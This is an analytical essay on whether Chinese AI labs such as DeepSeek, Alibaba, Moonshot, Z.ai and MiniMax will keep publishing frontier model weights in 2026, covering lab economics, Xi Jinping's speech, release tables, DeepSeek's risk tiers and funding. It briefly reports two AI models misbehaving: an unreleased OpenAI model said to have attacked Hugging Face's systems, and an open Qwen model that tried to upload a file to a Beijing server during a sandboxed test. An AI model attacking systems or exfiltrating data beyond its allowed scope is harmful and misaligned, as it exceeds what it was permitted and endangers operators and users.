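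In July ChinaTalk's team estimated what would happen when a Chinese lab built a model as capable as Mythos. Schneider gave a 20 per cent chance that the lab would release it with minimal interference, 65 per cent that ministries and trusted companies would get it first, and 15 per cent that the state would keep it secret. Two colleagues put the chance of a release with minimal interference higher, one at 35 per cent and the other at 45 per cent. The latter had raised his estimate after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without visible state scrutiny. A fourth member, Irene Zhang, thought secrecy was the most likely outcome, at 45 per cent. Even in the team's scenario for a release with minimal interference, Beijing responds afterwards with stricter licensing, including tests of new models' hacking ability.

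## The view that open release will last

People who expect open release to last think that China gains more by publishing a powerful model than by keeping it secret, even though secrecy would give its spies a tool and its companies a head start. Published models put Chinese technology into foreign software, help Chinese factories adopt AI, undercut American companies and improve China's standing abroad. Some founders also believe in openness for its own sake. But a steady supply of good second-best models would be enough to give China some of these benefits, so those benefits aren't reasons to publish a frontier model.

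### How adoption feeds development

The most detailed account of how adoption helps China is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes two cycles that reinforce each other.

The first feedback loop favoring open release is in software. A lab publishes a model, developers adapt it and post their versions, and other labs learn from the results. The next models are better and attract more developers. By the end of 2025, developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for any Western model family. Chinese labs also build on each other's work. ByteDance made a small video-captioning model from one of Alibaba's, and in late 2025 ByteDance's model was the most downloaded on the site.

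The second cycle takes place in factories. A manufacturer can take a free model, train it on data from its own production line and use it to inspect parts or guide robots. This work produces data that nobody could collect from the internet, which the manufacturer can use to improve the model and give it harder jobs. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI inspection reduced equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than 1 million yuan, or about $140,000, a year. Since August 2025, the government's "AI+ Initiative" has made spreading AI through the economy in this way the central aim of its AI policy.

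Neither cycle needs the strongest model. ByteDance's captioning model has only seven billion parameters, and Luong argues that small models connect the two cycles because a factory can adapt and run them cheaply. Alibaba could keep both cycles going while selling its largest model only through an API, roughly as it tried to do in April 2026. *Two Loops* is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies will keep publishing models of some kind, but weaker evidence that they will keep publishing frontier models.

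The benefits also may not go to the lab that pays for the training. A factory owns the data from its production line, and Alibaba sees that data only if the factory shares it. American labs can study the improved models on Hugging Face as easily as Chinese ones. So China as a whole could gain from a release that loses money for the lab. That would give Beijing a reason to encourage open release, and perhaps to pay for it, but the national gain alone wouldn't persuade a lab that cares only about its own profit.

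Chinese models also have a much smaller share of everyday use than of downloads. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93 per cent of visits to language-model websites worldwide in August 2025. That figure leaves out people who run a downloaded model themselves, but it suggests that few consumers had switched to Chinese models.

Widespread adoption could still let China set technical standards. Luong warns that if most developers start from Chinese models, China will shape the architectures, data formats and security features that the rest of the industry builds around. Cheung and Wang say open models also help China at home by giving its chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for.

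To keep this influence, Chinese labs would have to keep publishing competitive models. A developer who has built a product on Qwen can usually move to another free model more easily than a company can change its operating system. If Chinese labs stopped, American open models could replace theirs. This gives China a reason to keep publishing strong models, but those models only have to be better than other open models and don't have to match the best closed ones.

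### Prices and standing abroad

Undercutting American prices is a better reason to release frontier models openly. In January 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Luong, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Webster suggests that Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls may like that open models threaten the American labs' expensive business. An older model can take only the American labs' routine work. A Chinese lab has to release a model close to their best to threaten the prices of their best products, so this motive should grow stronger as Chinese models improve. But Beijing has more reason to want lower prices than the Chinese labs do, since low prices hurt Chinese sellers too.

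State media have celebrated the effect. Li Yang wrote in China Daily (*Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition*, 2026) that Chinese models supplied more than half of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model, so Chinese models' share elsewhere may be lower.

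Li also defended open models on security grounds. After an unreleased OpenAI model reportedly attacked Hugging Face's systems, safeguards on several closed models blocked investigators' forensic work, so they finished it with Z.ai's open GLM-5.2. Access to open models is a real advantage for defenders, but a lab could also give trusted investigators a less restricted model without publishing it.

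Open models are also useful in diplomacy. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) calls them China's biggest selling point internationally. Chinese diplomats present their country as the partner that shares AI, in contrast to the United States. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, argues that AI should be a shared resource rather than one monopolised by a few countries. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China instead describes a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, especially while the United States offers few cheap open alternatives.

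Relying on open Chinese models would be an unusual kind of dependence, because China can't switch off a model that another country has already downloaded. That also makes the models attractive. After Washington cut foreigners off from Mythos and Fable in June 2026, governments choosing a supplier had good reason to want a model that nobody could take away. Beijing would lose much of this advantage if it withheld its best models.

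### Liang Wenfeng's case for openness

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made the most developed argument for openness from inside a Chinese lab. In an earlier interview quoted in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* (Sun, 2025), Liang said that closed models give only a short-lived advantage and that open-sourcing is "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one".

Liang went further at a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026. A transcript leaked in July, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but its main message was already public. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*, Bloomberg had reported in May that Liang was promising investors more open models. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks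 spread, which makes it less likely that the transcript was invented.

In the Chinese transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek will probably publish even its strongest model because he sees no clear benefit in closing it. He says the company publishes the same model it serves to its own customers, and he explains why he thinks it loses nothing by doing so.

DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a server pays for itself in about ten months. If the server lasts five years, it brings in 60 ÷ 10 = 6 times its cost, which is probably what Liang means by a sixfold profit. Anyone else can download the model and sell access to it, but Liang thinks other companies run it much less efficiently. Let m be DeepSeek's price divided by its own cost, and k a competitor's cost divided by DeepSeek's. The competitor can undercut DeepSeek only if

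k < m.

At m = 6, Liang believes that no competitor can charge less than DeepSeek. At m = 100, even a company with twenty times DeepSeek's costs could, and he accepts that openness would then reduce his profit. In the terms used earlier for a single lab, C − O is close to zero if the lab runs its models very cheaply and charges modest prices, so a small B is enough to justify publishing. Liang also seems unworried about L, since he says he would help Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work.

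DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says Alibaba's or Tencent's costs are probably several times DeepSeek's, but outsiders can't easily check the multiple. If it is three, they could undercut DeepSeek even at its current prices.

The choice of m matters more. Liang told investors that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because customers would use almost as much. A company with the same model and a stronger interest in profit would raise its price and then have a reason to close the weights. Liang answers that greed attracts competitors, so a company that wants 5 per cent of world GDP will lose to one content with 1 per cent, which will in turn lose to one that wants 0.1 per cent. The argument is plausible when several companies can build equally good models, but it applies less to a lab so far ahead that nobody can offer a cheaper equivalent.

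Liang also wants to stay open to keep his staff. He calls a stable team DeepSeek's only core interest and says the vision that holds the team together requires openness. If he is right, he could lose researchers by closing the models, and they would be harder to replace than customers. He contrasts DeepSeek with another lab, unnamed in the transcript, which he thinks publishes its models reluctantly, so even by his own account his convictions are not typical of the industry.

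DeepSeek's priorities could change. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, accepted outside investment after refusing it for years, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He told the new investors that DeepSeek is still a company and has to survive, according to a translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026).

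### What the labs' promises are worth

MiniMax said in July 2026 that it would keep releasing the weights of its frontier models, and Alibaba promised that month to open its next Qwen model. A lab that breaks such a promise will annoy the developers and researchers it hoped to attract, so it has some reason to keep it. But nothing obliges it to. Only three months earlier, Alibaba had reserved its most capable models for paying customers, and Meta's policy has changed just as quickly.

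MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, which Luong takes as a sign of confidence in the commercial potential of open models. But shareholders may prefer a closed model if it earns more.

Under this wording, a lab could also publish its weights six months after opening the API, or remove some abilities first, and still say that it releases frontier models. Liang's statement that DeepSeek publishes the same model it serves is more useful, because outsiders can compare the two and might notice a difference.

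### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Many people hoped Xi Jinping would settle whether open release will last at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that he vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, but the official text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is more cautious.

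Xi offered four views on how all countries should develop AI. His only reference to open source is in the first, on openness and innovation, which says the world should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He didn't mention weights or frontier models, or promise that Chinese companies would publish anything. Sheehan points out that China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had a very similar line, and that "openness" in Chinese diplomacy often refers to trade and investment. Sheehan took Xi's sentence as a restatement of existing policy. Because much of the speech was a pitch to countries that want open models, he had expected Xi to endorse them more strongly if Beijing were fully committed to them.

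Xi's second view was that AI must be "secure and controllable". He called for measures against malicious use, a particular problem with open weights. But he also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security in AI or put one country's security above another's. Sheehan reads this as a dig at the United States. Beijing would also find the statement awkward to explain if it later kept Chinese models from foreigners on security grounds.

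Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying: "A man of wisdom adapts to changes; a man of knowledge acts by circumstances." He then spoke of preventing "loss of control". In the Chinese text, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against it. The official English translation doesn't make this connection. Sheehan thinks Xi may have been signalling that the current plan could change if the technology does.

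It isn't clear what Xi meant by losing control. Sheehan says Chinese officials use such language to refer to state control over technology, human control over AI and failures of industrial systems. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, believes this was the first time Xi had mentioned loss of control in connection with AI. She doesn't conclude that he shares the worries of Western AI safety researchers.

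Webster thinks Xi's speech leaves the tension between development and security unresolved, as the 2023 regulation on generative AI did. This reading fits the text better than Semafor's. Schaefer also thinks China isn't ready to abandon open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Sheehan expects officials and companies to quote Xi for their own aims, and the speech contains lines that either side could use.

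### Old praise and little money

Chinese officials began promoting open source before anyone had to decide whether to publish a dangerous language model. Webster traces Xi's phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 national AI plan, where it referred to sharing software and technical advances in general. Luong describes a longer effort to reduce dependence on foreign software, from the Red Flag Linux operating system in the early 2000s to OpenHarmony, Huawei's alternative to Android. Beijing could ban the publication of frontier model weights while still supporting such projects and saying that it encourages open source.

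The praise has not brought the labs much money either. Luong reports that local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI, and that some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. But cheap power helps closed models just as much, and millions cover little of the cost of frontier training. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. According to an article translated by Sinocism (2026), Liang put in 20 billion himself, and Tencent, the battery maker CATL and three other companies added 24 billion. The state's AI investment fund took part, but most of the money was private. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent" if DeepSeek gets into trouble. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* advises against taking this literally, since he was probably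 trying to reassure them that he would manage their money carefully.

But open release can last without subsidies if the labs want to continue and the state lets them. The October 2026 draft rules treat open source favourably. Webster questions why outsiders keep expecting a clampdown. He recalls a professor who said that American scholars, in their long wait for China to become democratic, were waiting for Godot, and he wonders whether predictions of a clampdown on open models are a similar mistake. The comparison is a useful warning, but so far the models that officials have allowed labs to publish have trailed the best American ones.

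## What the labs have released and withheld

From January 2025 to early December 2026, China's AI startups published the weights of most of their flagship language models, while its large internet companies usually withheld theirs. The table lists the main releases. "Not published" means that on 5 December 2026 customers could use the model only through an API or the lab's own products.

| Launch | Lab | Model | When the lab published the weights |
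|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | At launch |
| Late January 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | Not published |
| 2025 | Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | From 30 June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | At launch |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Not published |
| By April 2026 | Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | Not published |
| By April 2026 | Tencent | Flagship Hunyuan models | Not published |
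| By April 2026 | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 (video) | Not published |
| By April 2026 | Kuaishou | Kling 3.0 (video) | Not published |
| Spring 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo | Not published |
| About April 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-Omni | Not published |
| Between April and July 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | Not published |
| Between April and July 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 (preview) | Published |
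| June 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Published |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | After 11 days |
| 2 August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | After about a week, text-only version |
| 14 August 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | After staged access and safety evaluations |
| By mid-November 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | By late November |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Not published |
| Early December 2026 | MiniMax | M4 | Not yet, but promised after safety evaluations |

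Press reports are unreliable about which models people can download, because they often call a model open as soon as the lab promises to publish it. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called Kimi K3 open on 18 July, nine days before the weights came out. In December, 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026) ranked MiniMax M4 first among open models, but IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) noted that the testing company Artificial Analysis still listed M4 as closed.

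### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba has withheld its strongest Qwen models, which it names Max, since at least January 2025. Qwen's launch post that month offered Qwen2.5-Max through Alibaba's cloud API and a chat website, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was closed, unlike the other Qwen models. A week later, Alibaba (2025) called the model its "latest proprietary" one, and the word "latest" suggests that the company already had other closed models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the practice to late 2025, which would make Qwen3-Max the first case.

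Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max as a closed model nine days after DeepSeek R1 came out, just as open release was becoming the default. It sold closed Max models the whole time Qwen was becoming the world's most widely adapted open model family.

This changes the meaning of the closures in April 2026, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that Chinese labs were turning away from openness. Alibaba had long withheld its top models, but now it was withholding some lower-tier models too. In 2025 it had published Qwen3-Omni, which handles speech and video, but it kept the successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, closed. By the time of Qwen3.7-Max, it was publishing only the less capable Qwen3.6 models, such as one with 27 billion parameters. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba had also changed the Qwen team's leadership and started charging for its coding tool, and infers that the company wanted revenue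 more than reach.

Qwen3.7-Max was the top Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. It scored 56.6, just behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2. It is the strongest evidence in the table for the catch-up view, at least for the version that compares a lab with its domestic rivals.

Alibaba then changed course. On 19 July 2026 it promised that its next Qwen model would be open, and it previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It claimed the model was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, but Constantin (2026) noted in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* that the company had shown neither benchmarks nor weights. Alibaba opened the API on 2 August and published the weights about a week later. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active.

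*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model with downloadable weights, but also lists what the download lacked. Alibaba was still selling a better version through its API, which could read images and video and take in a million tokens at once. The downloadable version handled only text and had a shorter limit.

Alibaba reversed this change with its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November without releasing the weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). The model again had 2.4 trillion parameters. Bloomberg reported that smaller versions would follow soon (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). By 4 December Alibaba had released one of them under Apache 2.0, with 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal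 input and million-token context*, 2026).

Alibaba has launched at least six Max models since January 2025, counting a preview of Qwen3.6-Max, and has openly released one of them, in reduced form. The August 2026 release therefore looks more like an exception than a change of policy.

### Did Kimi K3 push Alibaba to reopen?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the Beijing government, though some news reports give the 17th. The company put a countdown to 27 July on the model's Hugging Face page. It published the weights that day, along with a technical report and three pieces of its training software, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

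K3 made a closed Qwen much harder to sell. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use that August, K3 scored 60 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 47. Qwen3.8-Max reached 58, which was still no better than a model people could already download. A lab in that position has few sales to protect, so the inequality set out earlier implies that it should publish. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* likewise presents Alibaba's release as an answer to Moonshot's, and says that Moonshot and Z.ai had been taking turns in the lead among open models while Alibaba was withholding its best ones.

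The dates don't prove this, however. Alibaba made its promise three days after K3's launch, but also two days after Xi Jinping praised open source at the same conference. Alibaba couldn't have trained its 2.4-trillion-parameter model in three days, so K3 could have affected only the decision to publish it.

Qwen4-Max had no clear lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already available when Qwen4-Max launched. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reported on 27 November that Moonshot had recently published Kimi's full weights. Stan reports that in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks through a command line, and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. On Artificial Analysis's test of work on large code repositories, the two were almost level, at 26 and 25 per cent.

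K3 probably made it easier for Alibaba to publish in August, but Alibaba seems to have needed another reason too, because it withheld Qwen4-Max even though it also faced a strong open rival then. Xi's speech is a plausible reason, since there was no comparable occasion in November.

By then Alibaba had also spent three months selling a model that it had given away. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The commerce ministry had also proposed its export controls. That proposal alone can't explain Alibaba's choice, because Moonshot faced it too and still published K3.1 Pro, a release that the Communist Party's main newspaper praised.

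Alibaba may still publish Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that Alibaba removed data meant to improve attack skills from the model's training and kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both said they will reduce their advanced models' hacking ability to lower the risks of open release. Reducing that ability would also make a closed model safer, so it is only a weak sign that either company plans to open its flagship.

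### Longer waits for the weights

In 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of R1 and Kimi K2 on the day they launched them. By the second half of 2026, the leading labs usually sold a new flagship model through an API before releasing its weights. Users waited 11 days for the weights of K3 and about a week for those of Qwen3.8-Max.

MiniMax plans to wait longer before releasing the weights of M4. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that the company will publish them after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. When MiniMax announced its previous flagship, M3, it also said the model "will be" open.

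A few weeks is a long delay when models are replaced so quickly. K3 was Moonshot's newest model for at most four months, so the 11-day wait was at least 9 per cent of that time. 快科技 says that Chinese labs released new flagships every three or four months in the second half of 2026, and expects the interval to return to two months. At that pace, a lab that waited a month before releasing each flagship openly would keep it closed for half of its time as the newest model.

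The delays could have several causes. Moonshot had a long report and extra software to prepare, while MiniMax and Z.ai cite safety testing. A lab also earns more while nobody else can host its model, whatever its reason for waiting. On the catch-up view, a lab will wait longer when it pulls ahead of its open rivals. M4 is level with K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, so MiniMax has little lead to protect. If it still hasn't published M4 by spring, safety testing will be a less convincing explanation.

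### The gap to American models

On 5 December 2026, M4 and K3.1 Pro both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any Chinese models. 快科技 gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 59, and Artificial Analysis gave another American model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65 in November. The best open Chinese model therefore trails Opus 5.5 by 12 points and Fable 5.2 by 18.

By this measure, customers who pay for a closed Chinese model get no more general ability than an open one offers. M4, which is closed, only matches the open K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max, also closed, can't score above 47 if M4 ranks first in China.

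These scores aren't comparable with August's, when K3 and GLM-5.3 both had 60, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests that make up the index. Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on a version with ten tests and 47 on a later one with nine. So although K3.1 Pro now scores 13 points less than its predecessor did in August, the drop isn't evidence that China has fallen far behind.

Rankings are a little more useful. In August Qwen3.8-Max placed fifth in the world, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Chinese models were close to the top then, but the current 12- and 18-point gaps are large. However, harder tests can separate models that looked equal on easier ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gap has opened since August.

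MiniMax doesn't expect to catch up with Opus 5.5 soon. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, said the next version, M4.1, would come closer but did not promise that it would overtake Opus 5.5. 快科技 guesses that M4.1 will be released before Chinese New Year. If both are right, MiniMax will still trail in early 2027 behind an American model that was already available in November 2026.

Chinese labs are already ahead on some tasks. In Alibaba's charts, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well above the 59.6 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Alibaba had little reason to favor Moonshot, whose model also beat Alibaba's own by a wide margin. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that in September DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the test.

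The most important test of the catch-up view hasn't happened yet. No Chinese lab has led the world in general ability, so nobody has seen what one would do with a world-leading model. However, Moonshot published a model that outperformed Opus 5.5 on a commercially valuable skill, which counts slightly against the view.

### Rank and type of company

In the second half of 2026, the leading Chinese labs tended to be more open than lower-ranked ones, which is evidence against the idea that labs close their models as they rise in the rankings. Moonshot and Z.ai published models at or near the top of the Chinese rankings. ChinaTalk reported in April that Baidu and Tencent were withholding their flagships, though neither had the strongest model in China. Baidu had published Ernie 4.5 but kept Ernie 5.0 closed.

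The type of company is a better predictor of open release than rank. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and the short-video company Kuaishou all had big businesses before the current AI boom, and they have usually withheld their strongest models. The startups DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have mostly published theirs. The clearest exceptions are Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba published, and GLM-5-Turbo, which Z.ai withheld, but Z.ai published the stronger GLM-5.2 within months.

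This pattern makes commercial sense. Internet companies can already put a new model in front of their cloud and app customers, so they gain less from the attention a free release brings than startups, which need it, and they have more sales to lose. The catch-up view may therefore be right about why labs release models openly but wrong about when they will stop, because startups might close their models once they have enough paying customers, even if they still trail the Americans.

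This comparison covers only nine companies, and they differ in other ways. DeepSeek's openness owes a lot to its founder's beliefs. Startups are also shorter of chips, so they give up less by publishing. A better test will come as the startups grow and face public shareholders. MiniMax is already listed, and Peng reported in September that DeepSeek had hired banks to prepare for a listing in Shanghai.

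### Video models

Supporters of the catch-up view can point to video generation as a field where Chinese companies have reached the front and closed their models. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, which generate video from written descriptions, are both proprietary. However, ChinaTalk calls them "globally competitive", a weaker claim than saying they lead the world.

Even if ByteDance's and Kuaishou's video models do lead, that may not be why they are closed. Both companies are large internet firms that would probably withhold a flagship model anyway. They also own two of China's biggest video platforms, so they can put the models straight into tools for the people who post there. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported in October that Kuaishou's Kling was considering a $1 billion stock market listing. Investors would probably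 pay less for Kling if its models were open, because any cloud company could then copy the service.

Misuse is another possible reason. Someone who runs a video model without filters can make convincing footage of real people, and ByteDance and Kuaishou would have to deal with the results on their own platforms. A company that publishes only language models has less of this problem.

MiniMax may be a useful comparison because it is a startup that also makes video models. On 31 July 2026 it released H3, which generates up to 15 seconds of high-resolution video with sound (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). Three days later, Zhang reported that MiniMax planned to open a new model, apparently H3 (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). If H3 is opened and is competitive, that would suggest that a lab's decision to release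 models openly depends more on the type of company than on the type of product. It would also leave ByteDance and Kuaishou with less of an advantage to protect.

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on the same day as H3 and reportedly plans to launch Seedance 3.0 in late December. If it then released Seedance 2.0 openly, it would be following Meta, which openly released Muse Spark 1.2 in October 2026 after launching a stronger model. Keeping all three versions closed would suggest that ByteDance's decision to release a model openly doesn't depend on how the model ranks.

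### DeepSeek's release tiers

DeepSeek has drawn up a policy that links a model's release to its rank, though for safety reasons. It posted a summary on its website on 3 December 2026 and had removed it by the next day. 观察者网 described the contents from copies that users had saved.

The policy covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones in each area and assigns it to a tier.

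| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Further analysis of how close the model comes to unacceptable risk |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The analysis must show a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

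DeepSeek tests the model without the filters it would use on its own servers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) adds that the company's new ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. The committee has at least seven members from the management, legal, safety, product and other teams.

The tiers depend on what competitors have already published. A DeepSeek model slightly better at hacking than any open model would belong in L2. If Moonshot published a still better one the next week, DeepSeek's would move down to L1 and need only a routine evaluation, though it would be as capable as before. The reasoning is that releasing it would then add little to what attackers can already get. But if several labs used the same rule, each release would make it easier for the others to publish.

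An L3 result doesn't rule out publication, and DeepSeek says in the policy that it remains committed to open weights. Proponents of both the catch-up view and the durability view can therefore cite the policy. DeepSeek removed the document within a day, so it isn't clear whether the company still stands by it.

### Models nobody has announced

Outsiders can tell that Alibaba left image and video input out of the published version of Qwen3.8-Max because they can compare it with the API version. They can't make that comparison for a model a lab has never offered to anyone. The table therefore covers only how labs treat the models they want people to know about.

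Labs certainly have models they don't release. MiniMax says it trained specialist models in 28 fields while making M4 and then merged them. These unreleased models were probably a step in building M4 rather than stronger products that MiniMax was withholding. A lab could also train a large model only to teach smaller ones, or use it to speed up its own research.

The shortage of chips makes it less likely that a lab is hiding a large flagship model. MiniMax says it ran into power limits on several kinds of chip during M4's development. A startup in that position would find it expensive to train a frontier model and earn nothing from it. A company as rich as ByteDance or a lab with state support could afford to.

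This matters most for the security view. If officials told a lab to keep a dangerous model secret, the lab would probably not announce it, and its next public release might be a weaker model with open weights. The table would still list the lab as one that publishes its flagships.

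## Whether open release can pay for frontier training

The Chinese startups that publish their strongest models don't yet earn enough from them to pay for training the next ones. Z.ai and MiniMax have traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, and their figures below come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement of the same name (2026). DeepSeek is still private, but The Information published some of its figures, which 黄 (2026) reports in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article on DeepSeek's plans to sell shares.

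| Lab and period | Revenue | Spending on models | Net loss | Money raised since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, January to June 2026 | $142 million | $317 million on research and development | $308 million | $4.0 billion in July |
| MiniMax, January to June 2026 | $117 million | $297 million on research and development | $358 million | $2.0 billion in July |
| DeepSeek, January to July 2026 | $71 million | $1.6 billion on chips and servers | $106 million | $15 billion in October |

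DeepSeek spent 23 times its revenue on computing, some of it to serve customers. Its loss is much smaller than this spending, probably because the accounts spread the cost of purchased chips over several years. In all of 2025 it spent only 1.2 billion yuan, about $180 million, so its monthly spending has risen roughly sixteenfold.

Z.ai seems to spend most of its research money on computing. It paid its entire staff 482 million yuan in the half-year, less than a quarter of its research budget. But a new flagship doesn't always need a new base model. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says it made the improvements with a month of further training. The company is now training a larger base model, which will presumably cost more.

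Z.ai's API revenue rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million in the same period of 2026. According to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a report on Moonshot's share sale, Z.ai put its annualised revenue at $1.6 billion in August, and MiniMax put its own above $800 million. Z.ai's figure equals $133 million a month, almost as much as it earned in the whole first half of 2026. Neither company has explained whether it counts only subscriptions and other repeat business or multiplies a recent month's total revenue by twelve.

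J.P. Morgan analysts expect Z.ai to take in 5 billion yuan in 2026 and make an adjusted profit by 2028 (Mo and Baptista, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*). That forecast implies revenue of about $100 million a month in the second half of 2026, which is consistent with most of the growth being real.

### Much more money than in April

ChinaTalk predicted in April 2026 that Chinese labs would close their models, relying heavily on a comparison with American labs' funding. ChinaTalk estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI.

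Six months later, DeepSeek raised $15 billion in a single round, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (TechNode, 2026). DeepSeek increased its target twice because demand was strong, according to *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). Z.ai's January listing raised $555 million, according to Mo and Chen (2026), and its sale of new shares in July raised seven times as much.

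The four startups raised about $30 billion between May and October, including DeepSeek's first outside round and more than $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May. This is less than a third of Son's stake in OpenAI, so ChinaTalk was right about the gap between the countries. But ChinaTalk was wrong to infer that Chinese labs would soon have to close their models to attract investors, since investors funded all four after they had published strong models.

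DeepSeek's October funding round was worth about 100 billion yuan, enough for about five years at the rate it spent on computing up to July, but the money may not last that long. An industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expects most leading Chinese models to grow to 5 to 8 trillion parameters next year, and computing costs could rise several times over, according to the article. If DeepSeek's spending triples, the new money will last less than two years.

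The large internet companies have other sources of income. *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), by the American venture capital firm Wing, puts Alibaba's cloud revenue at 158.1 billion yuan for its 2026 financial year and its total capital spending at 126.1 billion. Alibaba could pay for Z.ai's research many times over without earning anything from Qwen.

### How a lab earns from a free model

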